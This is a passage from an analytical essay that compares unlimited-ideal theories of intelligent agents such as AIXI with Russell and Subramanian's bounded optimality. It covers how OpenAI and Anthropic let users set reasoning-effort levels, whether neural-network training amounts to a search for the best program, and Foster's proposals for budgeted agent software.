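OpenAI has moved from a router towards letting users decide how long a model thinks. In November 2025 it said that GPT-5.1 Auto would send each query to the most suitable model, so most users would not need to choose. The same announcement, which Willison quotes in *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, said that the models would also adjust how long they thought. Many users had found the router opaque. The Decoder reported that by the time of GPT-5.4, automatic switching was an option in a settings menu. OpenAI's *GPT-6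 and other models in ChatGPT* now tells paying users to choose a thinking level with a slider. Business customers still have a setting that lets ChatGPT add thinking automatically.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort levels that developers can choose for the model: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Developers can also change the level during a conversation.

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the user sets an effort level as "soft guidance", and Claude decides on each request whether to think and how much. Anthropic's *Effort* lists the same five levels and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". The default level is medium for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and high for the other models. With Claude Fable 5.2, raising effort to high gives most of the improvement, and max often adds only a little over xhigh.

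In the theory's terms, an effort level works like an exchange rate between computation and quality, as β does in Ortega and Braun's rule. But OpenAI and Anthropic both advise developers to find the right level by experiment. OpenAI recommended the higher levels for GPT-5.6 when more reasoning "produces a measured quality gain", and Anthropic suggests that developers test each level on their own tasks. Such tests measure part of what Sunehag calls a system's grasp.

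Suppose a developer finds that moving a model from medium to high effort adds $0.30 to the average cost of a task and raises the success rate from 80% to 86%. The higher setting is worthwhile if a success is worth more than $5. The developer has estimated the value of the extra computation by trial, averaged over many tasks. With such estimates, the developer can identify the best single setting for a workload even if the model divides its effort badly within each task.

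More effort also helps only if the model was using too little. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises programmers to look at how a task failed. If Claude skipped a file or did not run the tests, they should raise the effort level. If it had all the relevant information and clearly tried but still got the answer wrong, they should choose a more capable model.

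## Should a theory of agents start from an unlimited ideal or a limited machine?

Developers now choose effort levels by trial and error, and researchers who want a theory to guide those choices disagree about where the theory should start. Hutter started with unlimited computing power, while Russell and Subramanian started with a limited machine.

### Solving the unlimited problem first

Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess, the first on the subject, described a perfect player that searches every legal line of play. The search is finite because a game is drawn after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Shannon then considered faster programs that play imperfectly.

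The online article *unbounded analysis* treats Shannon's paper as a model for research. In this approach, researchers first work out how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power, then look for a solution that a real computer could run. According to the article, researchers who can't solve a problem even with unlimited power are still confused about the work the program has to do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of advanced AI, based its research partly on this argument. In its example, a programmer has a computer the size of Jupiter and the simple goal of making the universe contain as much diamond as possible. MIRI argued that nobody yet knew how to build a beneficial AI system even by brute force, so faster computers would not be enough.

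Hutter thinks AIXI is the solution for general intelligence when computation is unlimited. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), he calls it a "gold standard" for practical programs to approximate, much as chess programs approximate exhaustive search. He believes AIXI solves the conceptual problems of AI and leaves "only" computational ones, and he compares it to quantum electrodynamics, a complete theory of all chemical processes. But a complete theory may help little in practice, since chemists discover most reactions without calculating them from quantum electrodynamics. Hutter concedes in the same article that AIXI still lacks a convincing notion of optimality.

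Chess is a favourable example because practical chess programs resemble Shannon's perfect player. They also search ahead, but stop early and estimate who is winning. In sorting, the practical method looks nothing like the unlimited one. With unlimited computing power, we could sort a list by trying every order until we found the right one, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders. Merge sort, which sorts small groups and then combines them, needs at most 69 comparisons for the same list, and trying to speed up the search through all the orders would not lead anyone to it. The unlimited solution shows what a sorted list is but doesn't help us sort one quickly.

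An ideal that ignores computing time can still be valuable. Russell gives an example from the 1980s, when companies were building expert systems, programs that imitated a specialist's reasoning with hundreds of rules. Many designers thought probability theory was impractical and invented their own ways of combining uncertain evidence. These methods worked with a few rules, but in larger systems they counted the same evidence more than once.

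Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of a disease, and fever is nine times as likely with the disease as without it. A fever raises the chance to 50%. But a system with separate rules for a high temperature and a hot forehead arrives at 90% if it treats them as independent evidence. This is a mistake under probability theory, however the program does its calculations. Judea Pearl's Bayesian networks made the correct calculation practical for many problems by representing which facts depend on which. The ideal was useful there because someone found a structure that made it fast to approximate. Nobody has yet found one for AIXI that works on large problems.

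### Starting with the machine

Russell and Subramanian suspect that idealised designs are poor starting points, partly for historical reasons. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, thought researchers should first find out what a program could do in principle and worry about speed later. Russell and Subramanian think this was probably right in the early days, but doubt that researchers would have taken this path if they had known how many problems are intractable. They add that a theory of what a program would do eventually cannot guide the search for a program that does well in the time available.

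Their mail sorter is slight evidence for this suspicion. A designer who began with the most accurate network and then looked for a faster one might settle on the best single network and never consider the sequence of networks that did better. But one simulation doesn't show that the same thing happens with more complex agents.

Another response to intractability, suggested by Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman in 1987, was to keep perfect rationality but limit the complexity of the environment until a program could find the right answer in time. This could work for a machine in a factory, but not for an agent whose designer can't control the problems it meets.

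The computer scientist Pei Wang goes further than Russell and Subramanian by defining intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment despite insufficient knowledge and resources, including time. By this definition, AIXI is not the most intelligent possible agent, because it has unlimited computing power. Bounded optimality does not fully meet the definition either, because it limits the machine but assumes that the designer knows the probabilities of different environments.

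A commenter in the online discussion *embedded self justification or something like that* doubts that a slow version of the right theory could work, because if an agent constantly relies on quick rules, a slower process meant to justify them never catches up. The commenter expects a helpful theory to be about producing fast rules. The worry is reasonable for an agent that has to check its own reasoning as it goes, but a designer can check the rules before the agent starts work.

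### Is training a search for the best program?

The main objection to bounded optimality is the one Das raised, that it leaves the designer to find the best program.

One reply is that engineers can now search for programs automatically by training neural networks. *From AGI to ASI* describes learning as a search through possible models. A network starts with random parameters. At each step, the training software measures the network's errors on some examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect them, and adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce them. In terms of bounded optimality, each adjustment moves the search from one program to another.

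Russell and Subramanian partly foresaw this. They expected learning to play a large part in finding the best designs, which they thought might be "rather arcane". They also expected researchers to pay more attention to whether learning converges on the best design than to the design itself. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's discussion of how a philosophy department should choose its PhD students. They agree with him that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating, a description that fits large neural networks well.

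But the reply succeeds only if training searches for the program the definition requires, the one with the highest utility in the agent's task environment. Most language models first learn to predict human-written text, and this stage does not reward them for acting well or deciding sooner. Developers then train them further, often with rewards for completing artificial tasks. According to *From AGI to ASI*, these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as the first, and even more. Task rewards are closer to the utility function in the definition, but they account for thinking time only if developers include it, as De Sabbata and colleagues did with their penalty per token.

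The choice of training tasks matters too. Suppose 90% of the training tasks are about programming and 10% about scheduling, but users bring equal numbers of each.

| Program | Success at programming | Success at scheduling | Average in training | Average in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 85% | 65% |
| B | 85% | 80% | 84.5% | 82.5% |

A perfect search would choose program A, which is best for the training tasks but much worse in use. Better training methods would not correct this, because the mistake is in the choice of tasks.

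Even with the right tasks and rewards, training may not end near the best program. The difficulty lies more in the search than in the amount of data. Suppose a designer tests every program of $B$ bits on the same $m$ independent tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. A standard statistical bound, of the kind Russell and Subramanian use to limit errors in their quality estimates, shows that every program's measured average is within $\epsilon$ of its true average, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

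$$m \ge \frac{B\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

The program with the highest measured average is then at most $2\epsilon$ worse than the best. For programs of 1,000 bits, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 140,000 tasks are enough, though the designer would have to test about 10<sup>301</sup> programs. Each extra bit adds only about 140 tasks but doubles the number of programs.

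Training avoids this by testing very few programs. A run with a million steps visits about a million settings of the parameters and relies on each being a little better than the last. This works very well in practice, but the bound above doesn't cover programs that training never visits. Rich and colleagues' hardness result also counts against any general guarantee.

There is also evidence that trained models have not been the best programs for their hardware. *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to run open-weight models of a given ability by a factor of about three each year. If a new model can do the same work on the same chips with a third of the computation, the old one left much room for improvement. Some of the gain may come from better network designs, which training within a single design cannot find. People still search for those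 designs, increasingly with help from AI.

Training therefore partly answers the objection, because it gives designers a practical way to find good programs, which Russell and Subramanian had only for very simple machines. But bounded optimality does not explain why training works. *From AGI to ASI* points out that brute-force search fails in almost every realistic domain, and that progress comes from making the search more efficient, for example with better starting assumptions or estimates of which options are promising. The definition of the best program does not help designers choose these assumptions or estimates.

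### Russell's later view

In the 2017 interview, Russell called starting with perfect rationality "a nonstarter" for AI. He said he was proudest of two contributions from the late 1980s and early 1990s, the formal definition of bounded optimality and metareasoning. He described practical success with metareasoning in game-playing programs, but did not claim that bounded optimality had produced a method for designing complex agents.

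Russell also hoped that one process for controlling deliberation could replace the separate algorithms engineers had written for different kinds of games. People who learn chess and then backgammon do not need an engineer to give them a new algorithm.

He doubted that learning from a blank slate could explain intelligence. He argued that it would do so only if a system that began with no knowledge became superintelligent just by receiving more experience, and he thought nothing was close to that in 2017. In a later podcast, The Gradient's *Stuart Russell*, he called deep learning a "weird way to go about it" when discussing how a system could generalise effectively without the full expressive power of formal logic.

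Training has since achieved much more than these remarks suggest. *From AGI to ASI* lists, among other results, an AI-generated proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Such results weaken Russell's doubts about learning as a route to capable systems. They don't settle the question about blank slates, because language models learn from a vast amount of human knowledge.

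### Thermodynamics and engines

Hutter and Legg also reassessed their approach in *From AGI to ASI*, written with colleagues at Google DeepMind. They still regard AIXI as the best-understood upper limit on machine intelligence. But the report concludes that practical, large-scale algorithms derived from AIXI remain "elusive", and that the theory arguably isn't the main driver of modern AI. It compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide a recipe for building a modern combustion engine.

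The comparison with thermodynamics makes AIXI look more useful as a benchmark than it is. Thermodynamics gives engineers a limit they can calculate. An engine that takes in heat at 900 kelvin and releases it at 300 kelvin can turn at most two thirds of that heat into work, so an engineer whose engine manages one third knows that its efficiency could at most double. Nobody can make the same calculation for an AI agent, because AIXI's score is uncomputable and depends on the choice of universal Turing machine.

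*From AGI to ASI* finds some support for current methods in the theory. If a large network can learn to predict well across many tasks, AIXI's formula suggests adding explicit planning to turn it into a general agent. It leaves open how far today's agent software adds such planning, and how far models trained with rewards learn to plan on their own. It also acknowledges that practical superintelligence may arrive before researchers unify the theoretical foundations.

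The two approaches can therefore describe the same training run. A theorist who starts from AIXI would ask how closely the network approximates an ideal predictor, while one who starts from bounded optimality would ask whether any other program on the same hardware would perform better. The second question is closer to what a user cares about, but neither approach provides a practical way to measure how far a large model falls short.

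### Bounded rationality as a basis for engineering

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, October 2026) applies Simon's idea to the design of agent software. Foster argues that operating systems are good at controlling programs written in advance, but not agents that pursue a goal and work out what to do as they go. An agent must decide how much computation, money and human attention to use on each decision. Foster therefore wants agent software to include budgets that reflect the value of a goal, and agents that simplify their approach instead of failing when a budget runs low.

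These are problems of metareasoning, but Foster takes mainly vocabulary from the theory. The paper does not cite Russell and Subramanian's work on bounded optimality or use its theorems. Foster describes an agent as a goal, a policy generator, a memory and an interface to the environment. He calls this a conceptual description and says a rigorous model is still to come.

One of Foster's formal criteria for good behaviour is regret, the gap between the agent's performance and that of an optimal policy with full information. This makes the unlimited ideal the standard again. In the earlier example with three procedures and a random deadline, the best program on the machine earns 0.25, while an agent that could give the best procedure's answer instantly would earn 0.7. The best program therefore has a regret of at least 0.45. Under bounded optimality, its regret would be zero, because it would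 be compared only with programs that can run on the same machine.

Another criterion is a safety envelope, a set of states the agent must never leave. Checking every plan an agent might produce may be intractable, so Foster recommends enforcing the most important limits with a small, trusted program outside the agent. For example, this program could block any payment over budget. This advice is sensible, but it comes from computer security and would apply equally to an agent with unlimited computing power.

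Some existing theorems could help with Foster's programme. For example, the doubling schedule could help an agent have a usable answer ready when its budget runs out without warning. Bounded optimality is harder to apply because it requires a utility function and a probability for each environment, while Foster's agents often receive incomplete goals and have to discover what their tools do by using them.
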